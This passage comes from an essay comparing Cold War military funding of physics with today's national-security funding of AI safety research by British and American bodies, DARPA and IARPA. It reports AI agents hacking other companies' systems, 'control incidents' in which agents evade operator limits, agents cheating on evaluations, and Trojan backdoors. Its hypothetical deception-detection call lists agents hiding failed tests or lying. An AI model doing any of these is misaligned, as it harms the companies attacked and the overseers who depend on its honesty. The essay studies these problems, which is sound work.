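The hearings made both sides change their arguments. Anderson's 1972 article had been about what physicists could derive in practice, but he now called the higher-level laws independent outright and stressed their usefulness much more. Supporters of the SSC promised cancer treatment, magnetically levitated trains and better computers. Leon Lederman, Fermilab's former director, said in 1992 that such benefits "would be a crazy reason to build the SSC", but he had also testified that work on accelerator magnets had made medical magnetic resonance imaging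 (MRI) possible. Nicolaas Bloembergen, the maser pioneer, disputed this in a letter that became part of the congressional record, writing that "MRI would be alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed."

Martin thinks the solid-state physicists gave members of Congress a way to vote against the SSC without appearing to oppose science. He does not claim that philosophy defeated the project. Representative Sherwood Boehlert of New York, one of its main critics, argued in 1993 that science was made up of separate disciplines and that opposing the SSC was not opposing science. Particle physicists had won support for Fermilab in the 1960s, during the Cold War, with much the same argument about fundamental laws that they later made for the SSC. The argument's success then and failure in 1993 are some evidence for Kevles's view, although Fermilab was also a much smaller request.

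### Depending on a rationale without doing military work

In 1990 particle physics was Kevles's best example of a field that flourished on defense money. Five years later he attributed its troubles to the loss of its connection to national security. The two claims are consistent, but the second makes the first less reassuring for physicists. They chose their own questions about quarks and the Higgs field, but they did not control the government's reason for funding such expensive research.

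Forman's argument was about the content of physics, so the SSC mostly falls outside it. No officer steered particle physicists toward devices. The security rationale instead affected the size of their field, the scale of their machines and how far ahead they could plan. It may also have affected what they believed about their patron. Roy Schwitters, the SSC's director, took the cancellation to mean that the country now regarded "curiosity-driven science" as a luxury. He seems to have assumed that the country had been paying for curiosity. If so, he misunderstood why the field had been funded, whereas the illusion Forman described concerned the effect of funding on research.

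This kind of dependence is hard to detect while the money lasts. Particle physicists would probably have chosen nearly all of their work anyway, so f in the illustrative budget was close to one for them. A high f is evidence against distortion, but it does not make a field secure, because a patron interested in the field's possible uses can lose that interest for reasons unrelated to the physics. After American support fell, physicists had to study the Higgs boson in Europe.

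### The security case for quantum technologies

Quantum technologies now have the clearest security rationale of any part of physics. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer, which would store information in the quantum states of atoms, electrical circuits or other small systems, could quickly factor very large numbers. The difficulty of that problem protects much of the world's encrypted communication, so an intelligence agency would want such a machine and would worry about a rival getting one first. Armed forces are also interested in quantum sensors, which might let ships and aircraft navigate without satellites. The stated purpose of the National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 was to speed up quantum research "for the economic and national security of the United States".

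Recent budgets show how much that case can be worth. In May 2025 the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by more than half for fiscal year 2026 but keeping its research on quantum information and artificial intelligence at existing levels. It also proposed cutting the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which pays for most American particle physics, by about 14 percent, and again listed quantum research as a priority. Under that plan, physicists who could describe their experiments as quantum information science would have been much safer than those who could not. Congress did not follow the plan. In January 2026 it gave the foundation about $8.75 billion, roughly 3 percent less than before, and slightly raised the Office of Science's budget.

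A dependence like the one Kevles described is therefore forming in the executive branch's ranking of subjects, but not yet in Congress's funding of physics as a whole. The money is also less concentrated than in 1954, because the 2018 act works mainly through civilian agencies, and technology companies and private investors pay for a good deal of the research on quantum computers. The civilian agencies are only a partial safeguard, since the AEC was also civilian.

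Anyone who accepts Forman's argument should worry about quantum research, because a sponsor who wants to break codes has reasons to prefer some machines and problems to others. The AEC, by contrast, did not care which particles physicists found. The code-breaking rationale for this funding may weaken with time. In August 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. As governments and companies adopt them, a machine that can break the old codes will be worth less to an intelligence agency, except for reading messages it has already intercepted and stored.

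## National-security money in AI safety research today

The British and American governments now also use national security to justify research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). This research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure, or the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The main British government body for this work is the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is much smaller and has had three names since 2023. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence."

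Neither the British institute nor the American center is legally a defense agency. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American center is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards. A count of Pentagon money would therefore exclude both. Forman counted the AEC as a defense agency because of what it did, and by that standard both would probably qualify.

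Both bodies test AI models with their own staff, whereas the postwar Office of Naval Research mainly paid professors to do research on campus. When the American center looked for outside experts in late 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered government jobs, guest positions and joint projects with nonprofit organizations.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to SC Magazine UK, Michelle Donelan, the minister then responsible, called it the first state-backed organization to work on advanced AI safety "for the public interest". She expected it to help the government understand the risks of advanced AI and decide how to govern the technology.

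In February 2025 her successor, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the risks he had in mind: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, attack computer systems, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the Ministry of Defence's research organization) and the National Cyber Security Centre. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

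The government also announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Someone studying whether an AI system treats job applicants unfairly would have to look for another sponsor.

It is less clear how much this changed the institute's work. Kyle said in the same press release that the work would stay the same, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But the criminal misuse team and the emphasis on working with the defense laboratory were new. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the laboratory in the *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defense, where AI Now thought the systems' weaknesses could endanger national security. The government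 had said the partnership's purpose was to assess risks. A laboratory that also serves the armed forces could both assess risks and help develop military uses of AI, and the announcement alone does not show which would matter more.

The press release also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, an American AI company, to explore using its model Claude in public services. The government thus hoped for economic growth from a company whose models its own institute was evaluating. The Navy had an interest in the physics it paid for, but it did not also rely on physicists to sell products to the public.

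The emphasis on security still allowed for the possibility that AI systems might cause harm on their own. When Kyle explained the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, his examples were all of people misusing AI (Kyle 2025). But in a written statement the same day, he cited a warning in an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that risks might also come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament 2025). Kyle said that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

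In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with about £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems to the aims their developers intend. Its partners included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud-computing company and Canada's AI safety institute. The fund resembles the Navy's old contracts more closely than anything else the two institutes do, although the Navy did not share the cost with companies whose products were being studied.

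Kyle told Parliament that the institute would test models from any country, whether or not they were openly released. He said it would share its research with Britain's allies, which is not the same as publishing it. Companies can give the institute access to their models by agreement. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Microsoft signed a testing agreement with the institute in 2026.

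### The American center's new mandate

Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. On June 3, 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the title of his statement described as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). According to NIST (2025), the center would stay within the agency and become industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial AI.

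Lutnick complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*), yet he gave the center mostly security tasks. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and to look for foreign influence spread through rival countries' AI systems. It was also to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In an opinion piece that July, Carvao (2025) saw the change as a move away from reducing long-term risks and toward speed and global competitiveness.

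The center has kept this mandate under its latest name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes four main kinds of work:

- It writes guidelines for securing AI systems and helps companies develop voluntary standards.
- It leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security.
- It compares American and foreign systems, and searches foreign ones for security flaws and hidden malicious behavior.
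- It represents American interests abroad, where it is supposed to ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

The center also develops evaluation methods with the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and several other parts of the government.

The word "demonstrable" matters because many safety researchers worry about abilities that no present model has. An evaluator can show that a model gives useful advice on attacking a computer network, but nobody can yet show how a much more capable model would behave. Research on that question therefore fits the mandate less easily, though the phrase "such as" leaves officials some room. The mandate does not mention unfair treatment or the effects of AI on employment. It names covert malicious behavior as something to look for in adversaries' systems, but not in American ones.

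### Testing and publication

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They build on earlier partnerships, which the center and its partners have renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan. Companies give the center access to their models, often before public release, and frequently reduce or remove the safeguards that make the models refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators need such versions because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped to make a weapon. Experts from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

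By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The agreements support classified testing, although the center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The announcement promised that companies would get help improving their products and that officials would get a clear view of what AI could do. It did not say whether the results would be published.

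There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a chemical weapon could be dangerous, and a company will be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if competitors might learn its weaknesses. But secrecy makes it hard for other scientists to check the tests. The Navy's early university program, by contrast, was almost entirely open.

In late 2024, the center and the British institute published results from joint tests of American models made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The center's known reports from 2026 include two on Chinese models. NIST's news listings include an April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and a joint project with the British institute. The center also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The developers of both Chinese models published the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers could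 run the models and repeat the tests, which is not possible with an unreleased American model.

By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says more broadly that the center had stopped publishing its research. That needs some qualification, because the center still issued guidance that autumn, and in late October the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale meant the tests to help government agencies. The work that disappeared from public view seems to be the evaluations of particular systems, which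 matter most to anyone asking whether a model is safe to use.

### After the White House accord

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, which can take a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision, had broken into other companies' systems. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems worked as intended, and promised to keep their tools from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. The administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

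By September 30, the day after the signing, NIST had adopted the president's vocabulary and retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*. The center's name changed too, but its budget did not visibly grow. The Associated Press still put it at $10 million a year in November.

On October 4 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. His post descends from the one John Foster held when the services applied the Mansfield Amendment. The new force gives intelligence and defense officials a larger part in directing AI policy, but this does not mean they fund the center.

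The White House also became more involved with the center. In the spring Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by the news site The Information, the administration was planning in October to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

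Two former officials told the Associated Press that center staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. There is no public case yet of anyone changing a result, but outsiders would struggle to detect one if the evaluations stay unpublished.

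The center is also poorly placed to resist pressure because its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since run the center as acting director. In June the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte of California that would write the center into law and authorize funding for it (Roll Call 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). Such a law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to reshape the center by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025.

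### When an AI agent acts on its own

The hacking incidents led the security agencies to take up one neglected question. In October 2026 the center, the National Security Agency and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA 2026), guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge.

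The ten recommendations are voluntary and follow the stages of an incident. Companies should build controls and train staff beforehand, watch for unexpected activity, and test whether their monitoring can be trusted. When an incident occurs, they should preserve evidence, stop the agent, and verify that they can contain it before letting it work again. Finally, they should tell the affected parties and the government, and share information with the public.

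The guidance weakens the claim that national-security sponsors will always reduce AI safety to human enemies misusing machines. Its definition expressly excludes actions that an adversary ordered, so an intelligence agency was helping to write advice about AI systems that act on their own. But the advice covers how to notice and contain such behavior, not why an agent behaves that way or how to train one that would not. The definition would also exclude harmful actions ordered by the agent's operator.

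The center has done some work on behavior as well as containment. For example, it has written on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Such cheating bears directly on the center's main task, because a test cannot measure a model's ability if the model has found a way to pass without doing the work.

### Defense and intelligence research programs

The defense and intelligence agencies also fund research on the reliability of AI. The best-known programs deal mainly with enemy attacks. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, which supported defenses against inputs designed to fool an AI system, such as a pattern on a road sign that makes a camera misread it. In 2025 DARPA began SABER to develop teams and tools for attacking AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would, to find their weaknesses.

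The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, has worked on a different kind of attack since 2019. Its TrojAI program aims to detect "Trojans", hidden behaviors planted in a model during training. A model with a Trojan works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, such as a certain symbol in an image. NIST has run tests for the program in which researchers try to tell altered models from clean ones. It has published test models and results, so intelligence funding for AI research does not always require secrecy.

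A method for finding planted behavior might also help find harmful behavior that a model learned by accident. But an experimenter who plants a Trojan knows exactly what a successful detector should find, whereas nobody knows this in advance when the behavior arises unintentionally. Programs built around an attacker can therefore produce useful tools for AI safety while leaving out the harder problem of checking a system's own aims.

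### The size of the money

The American center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which the Associated Press puts at roughly $80 million. In 1948, the Office of Naval Research spent about $20 million on its physical sciences program alone, or some $270 million in today's money. That is about 27 times the American center's budget and three times the two institutes' budgets combined.

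The two budgets do not show what share of AI safety research depends on national-security money. A proper count would add spending by DARPA, IARPA and the military research offices to the British institute's grants, then compare the total with spending by AI companies and charities. This comparison does not examine those sums. Forman, by contrast, could start from records showing where most academic physicists got their money.

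## Whether the physics debate carries over to AI safety

Forman's argument about physics had four premises: almost all the money came from defense agencies, those agencies had purposes of their own, research moved toward those purposes, and physicists did not notice. For AI safety research, only the premise about purposes clearly holds. National-security agencies do not provide most of the money, and there is little evidence either way about the other two premises.

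### Who holds the money and the models

In 1954 defense agencies supplied 98 percent of the money for academic physics research. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund for outside research, has a much wider range of sponsors. The institute now puts the fund at more than £27 million and lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud-computing company, Canadian and Australian government bodies, and several charities among its backers.

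Private spending on AI as a whole is also far larger than public spending on academic research. The National AI Research Resource, a partnership that gives American researchers computing power, data and training, supported more than 600 projects in its two-year pilot. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that companies invest roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar the government gives this program. The ratio compares one small program with an entire industry, most of whose spending has nothing to do with safety, so it is not comparable to Forman's percentages. It helps explain, however, why universities cannot match the companies' equipment.

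The companies also control the leading models, and scientists need the owner's permission to examine the inside of an unreleased one. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, therefore offers access to very large models and computers as well as research projects, through a program that DARPA runs with the NSF and the American center. A sponsor that arranges this access can influence what a university group studies even if it pays only part of the group's costs. But the government shares that influence with the companies, because they have to agree to provide the models.

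If Forman's argument depends on one kind of patron holding nearly everything, AI companies are the closest match in AI safety to the postwar military. They employ many of the researchers and own what the researchers study.

### What the sponsors want

DARPA's guide concerns AI for "warfighting functions", including systems that act too fast for people to supervise in the usual way. DARPA thinks companies neglect the problems such systems raise because solving them brings no immediate profit. It also hopes the program will help "steer the broader AI community" toward abilities that national security requires. Forman had to infer much about sponsors' influence, but DARPA openly states that it wants to influence a whole field.

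However, these purposes overlap with AI safety. The program covers interpretability (explaining why a model behaves as it does), control (building systems that reliably carry out human intentions), and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attack). Safety researchers with no military connection study all three. The guide also covers agents whose learned goals differ from their operator's, one of the main worries in alignment research.

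The case for treating alignment as a security matter rests on this overlap. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment and national security, begins with the prospect of armed forces using advanced models to analyze intelligence, support cyber operations and plan, and adds that China's army is trying to put such models into its command systems. An officer who relies on a model needs to know whether it will pursue aims that nobody gave it. The Federation of American Scientists argued that the White House science office and the NSF should prioritize research on AI assurance and security, with expertise from DARPA and other agencies. It feared that ordinary bureaucratic procedures would leave the government permanently behind. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a program led by DARPA, and AI Forge is the result.

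Among critics of the turn from safety to security, the AI Now Institute worried about military uses of AI, while *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects to the way AI companies have redefined safety. Engineers in defense and critical infrastructure have long taken safety to mean protecting lives, the environment and essential equipment, and they judge it for a particular system in a particular use. Companies that want their models in military systems propose broad tests of what a model can do. The paper argues that these tests cannot replace the older methods, and that confusing safety with security weakens both. If that is right, a military sponsor that insisted on its own traditional standards could improve AI safety research, and the greater danger would be letting the companies set the standards.

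*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once officials equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat choices with several reasonable answers as matters of national survival, which makes regulation very hard to defend. OpenAI, Google and Amazon used the language of national security when advising the government on the Action Plan.

The same thing can happen to a research question. In its section on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. It asks researchers to protect such systems against an enemy who feeds them corrupt data. A safety researcher who first wanted to study whether the benefits outweigh the risks would need other funding, because DARPA treats that question as settled in this section.

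### Seven thousand grant calls

The strongest published criticism of military funding for AI research is *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a study by Widder, Gururaja and Suchman of what defense agencies asked researchers to do. They started with 46,175 calls for proposals from the federal government's grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and then kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format, dated from late 2007 to late 2023. To find documents to read closely, they built a searchable database, grouped calls whose titles recurred from year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. They concentrated on three recurring basic research programs and a selection from 101 search results for DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

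Widder and colleagues found that agencies often attached military uses to research they called basic. A 2024 fellowship named after Vannevar Bush invited "blue sky" proposals but required them to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for research on laser sensing suggested that the technique might help aim artillery. The researchers also noticed a recurring argument they call "one small problem", in which an agency praises a technique, says that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, and asks for research to close the gap. For example, a 2021 call praised the success of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) at chess and Go, then questioned its value for practical problems.

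Widder and colleagues conclude that agencies and researchers enlist each other. Academic ideas shape the military's hopes, which in turn shape what academics propose. Their account of the facts is close to Kevles's, but they judge the arrangement more as Forman does, because they think it implicates researchers in American militarism.

Their examples also show an agency following the field. New techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after academics had taken them up. Calls from 2017 and 2018 cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, and several calls excluded proposals that used it. Deep learning spread through AI research anyway, and companies paid for much of it, so the Defense Department did not lead the largest change in AI during these years. By 2024, calls in applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science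 all stressed the importance of AI.

It has had more influence on how researchers work. Widder and colleagues cite an earlier study led by Gururaja, which looked at natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. When the department moved from patient funding to judging projects by standard tests, the change affected the field's direction and culture. Among the six meanings of "content", this is evidence about methods more than the choice of problems.

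A funding call shows what an agency hoped to pay for, but not who applied, who won or what the winners did. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the contracts would extend their research. Their documents also end in 2023, the year Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, and most have little to do with safety. The documents are therefore much better evidence for Forman's premise about the funders' purposes than for his claim that the research followed those purposes.

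AI safety research is also difficult to test in this way because it has no long-settled set of problems, whereas Harvard's physicists could name the specialty they planned to leave in 1944. Researchers still disagree about whether unfair treatment by AI systems belongs in the field. A sponsor that arrives this early may help define the field, as missile defense helped to form nonlinear optics. That influence could be deeper than moving an established field, and it would be harder to detect because there would be no earlier pattern to compare with. AI as a whole is not an independent baseline either, since the Defense Department was arguably its first major investor.

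### Whether researchers notice

Forman thought physicists had an illusion of autonomy, but AI researchers have at least argued in public about who pays them. According to Widder and colleagues, the label "basic research" gives scientists "moral wiggle room" by letting them think of their work as unconnected to its military uses. This differs from Forman's illusion because the scientists may know what their sponsor wants.

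One of their examples is Carnegie Mellon University, which gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department. In a debate about this funding, its computer science school distinguished weapons research from other military research. The school counted Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as a non-weapon because the university itself had not built any weapons onto it.

Gururaja, who worked at Carnegie Mellon, and his coauthors thank the university in their paper's acknowledgments for its "enthusiastic institutional support for the military", which they say largely inspired the paper. Gururaja also notes that military money pays for part of his other work. So a researcher can take defense money and still criticize its influence on his field. But that influence is probably easier to see in a grant call than in one's own taste in problems, so his example does not show that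 Forman's fourth premise is false for most people.

Focusing on military money can also hide other influences. Wolfe criticizes historians who trace and condemn ties to the defense industry as though doing so excused the rest of science. An AI safety researcher funded only by companies could likewise assume her work is free of such influence, even though those companies have their own aims and may sell the systems she studies.

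### What safety researchers can bargain with

Mutual use requires each side to have something the other wants and some freedom to refuse. Physicists could offer the skills behind their wartime successes, and *Scientists and the State*, a study of the legacy of the Second World War, gives an example of the bargaining power this brought. In 1950 the Navy wanted the physicist Jerrold Zacharias to lead Project Hartwell, a study of how to protect overseas shipping. Zacharias had been appalled by the constraints that scientists accepted on an earlier military project, and the Navy agreed to his terms. He also insisted that information pass freely between groups, although the Navy's bureaus usually shared it only with people who needed to know.

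Safety researchers have no success comparable to radar. If their work prevents a disaster, it may be hard to prove that the disaster would otherwise have happened.

AI companies are in a stronger position than university researchers. DARPA drew the challenges in its AI Forge guide partly from a January 2026 workshop, where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies agreed on them. DARPA's description of the meeting mentions no university researchers. The agency published the challenges in June and invited universities to propose solutions. In the 1950s, professors sat on the committees that advised the government and then went back to their departments. In AI Forge, company representatives seem to have taken much of that advisory role.

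Universities will be part of the forum that runs the program. DARPA says the forum will "fund, guide, and manage" their projects along with industry and government. This sounds like closer supervision than the Navy gave university physicists in 1948, though much depends on how the forum uses its powers.

A company can also turn the Pentagon down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly said no to the Pentagon in a dispute that became public by March 2026 (The Nation, 2026). In the magazine's view, the dispute had drawn attention to military uses of AI in surveillance, automated targeting, autonomous weapons, and the control of nuclear weapons. Anthropic had other customers, whereas few physics departments in 1950 could have refused all defense money and kept their research at the same scale.

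Kevles's account therefore fits the companies better than it fits university researchers. The researchers still gain equipment and models they could not afford, and the NSF hopes people will move more easily among universities, companies and the government. Researchers who dislike a security agency's terms can also apply to charities and companies, whereas physicists had much less choice in 1954. But these other sponsors protect the range of research only if they will fund questions that security agencies ignore. A company and an intelligence agency might both prefer to fund a better way to monitor an AI system than a study of whether the system should be used at all.

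### A hypothetical call on deception

Suppose a researcher wants to know when AI models deceive people and how anyone could tell. She might say that a model deceives when it leads someone to believe something it internally represents as false. Suppose a defense agency then publishes the following hypothetical call, with several phrases that resemble ones in DARPA's guide.

> Proposers should develop low-latency methods to detect deception by AI agents that deviates from operator intent. Methods must succeed on mission-relevant benchmarks and must not degrade mission performance.

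The word "operator" makes the largest change. The researcher's original question covered all of these cases:

| Case | Does the call cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent hides a failed test from its operator | Yes |
| An agent lies to its operator because an enemy planted a trigger | Yes |
| An agent bluffs in a negotiation on its own initiative, and its operator is pleased | Unclear |
| An agent misleads the public on its operator's orders | No |

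The detection method might be the same in every case, but the call defines deception as a kind of disobedience, so a model that lies when told to no longer counts as part of the problem.

The benchmarks would affect the experiments. To score a detector, a researcher needs examples she knows are deceptive, and the quickest way to get them is to instruct or train a model to lie. The resulting detector may work on those lies but, like the detectors in the intelligence agencies' Trojan program, miss behavior that a model learned by accident.

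The requirement that a detector "must not degrade mission performance" affects which of its mistakes count. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 statements a day, 10 of them deceptive. One setting of the detector catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 1 percent of the honest statements, which is about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. A stricter setting produces one false alarm a day but catches only 4 of the 10. An operator during a mission would probably prefer the stricter setting, while someone worried about a single disastrous lie would prefer the first and accept the interruptions. The science is the same at both settings, but the sponsor's definition of success decides which result looks better.

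A "low-latency" detector has to work quickly while the agent is running. A two-year study of why training sometimes produces deceptive models would not yield one, so the researcher would have good reason to propose something else, even if she thought the study was more important.

DARPA's real guide is broader than this invented call. It encourages testers to look for deception and gradually changing goals, and to judge the likelihood of rare disasters as well as an agent's average performance. It also calls for evaluations that agents cannot game by recognizing a test. But it repeatedly uses the operator's intent as the standard for an agent's behavior.

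The British fund words its aims differently. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects should address risks to "our collective security" from misaligned AI. Its two questions are how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The study of training that the invented call discouraged would fit the second question well. So security language does not have to narrow a question, though research on deception ordered by an operator would probably fall outside this fund too.

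A researcher could also win the hypothetical grant and still pursue her own question. She might write "operator" in the proposal and then test her detector on all four cases, which would take little extra work if the detector reads the model's internal states. The call's wording would then have made little difference to her research. But if she tested only the two cases the call clearly covered and started her next proposal from those results, the sponsor would have changed her question.

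### Signs of redirection

Historians of physics had to reconstruct what sponsors did from whatever papers survived. AI safety researchers could start collecting better evidence now.

Comparing groups that narrowly won grants with groups that narrowly lost would help show whether funding changes what researchers study. Counting topics before and after funding would not be enough, because interests change for other reasons and sponsors choose people who already share theirs. Suppose both sets of groups had devoted 40 percent of their papers to how deception arises in training, and three years later the share is 20 percent among the winners and 35 percent among the losers. The general drift of the field would explain about 5 points of the winners' decline, and the grants about 15. If the winners had also doubled their output, they would still be writing as many papers on the subject as before,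 so shares and numbers of papers would again support different conclusions. The comparison would also miss anyone who read the call for proposals and decided not to apply.

The order in which ideas appear is easier to check. DARPA plans to revise its challenges every six months. If new topics appear in researchers' papers before the guide, the agency is following the field, as it apparently did with deep learning. If they appear in the guide first and then spread among groups that had shown no interest in them, the agency is more likely to be redirecting the field. The dates would be suggestive but not conclusive, because company and university researchers may discuss a topic privately before it appears in either place.

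Restrictions on publication are harder to interpret. Corson's *What price security?*, a Physics Today article about a National Academy panel, quotes Admiral Bobby Inman's view that the needs of science and security inevitably conflict. A researcher who shares the government's fear of chemical weapons may gladly leave out a dangerous detail, which is consistent with mutual use. It would be more worrying if a sponsor held back findings that its own system was unreliable, although the sponsor could claim that an enemy would exploit them. Carnegie Mellon's policy, as Widder and colleagues describe it, requires military research to be open to publication by default. It allows restricted work in semi-autonomous units, and in academic departments by exception. Universities could record how often they make such exceptions. A rising number would show secrecy moving into ordinary academic research,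 even if each restriction seemed reasonable.

The best long-term evidence may be what students study once they can choose their own topics. Where they work is weaker evidence, because the Vannevar Bush fellowship's stated aims include training students for the defense workforce, and it would be unsurprising if many took defense jobs. If former students who move to unrestricted funding still define deception as disobedience to an operator, they have adopted the sponsor's question, but if they return to the cases the call left out, they probably used the grant to pursue their own.

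A funder could also test the effect of wording directly, which nobody did in 1948. It could randomly assign researchers to receive one of two versions of the same call, with equal money and deadlines. One would ask how to detect deception "of the operator", and the other deception "of anyone". Comparing the proposals would show how much the phrase changes what researchers offer to study. The funder would still have to compare their later papers to learn whether they did what they had proposed.
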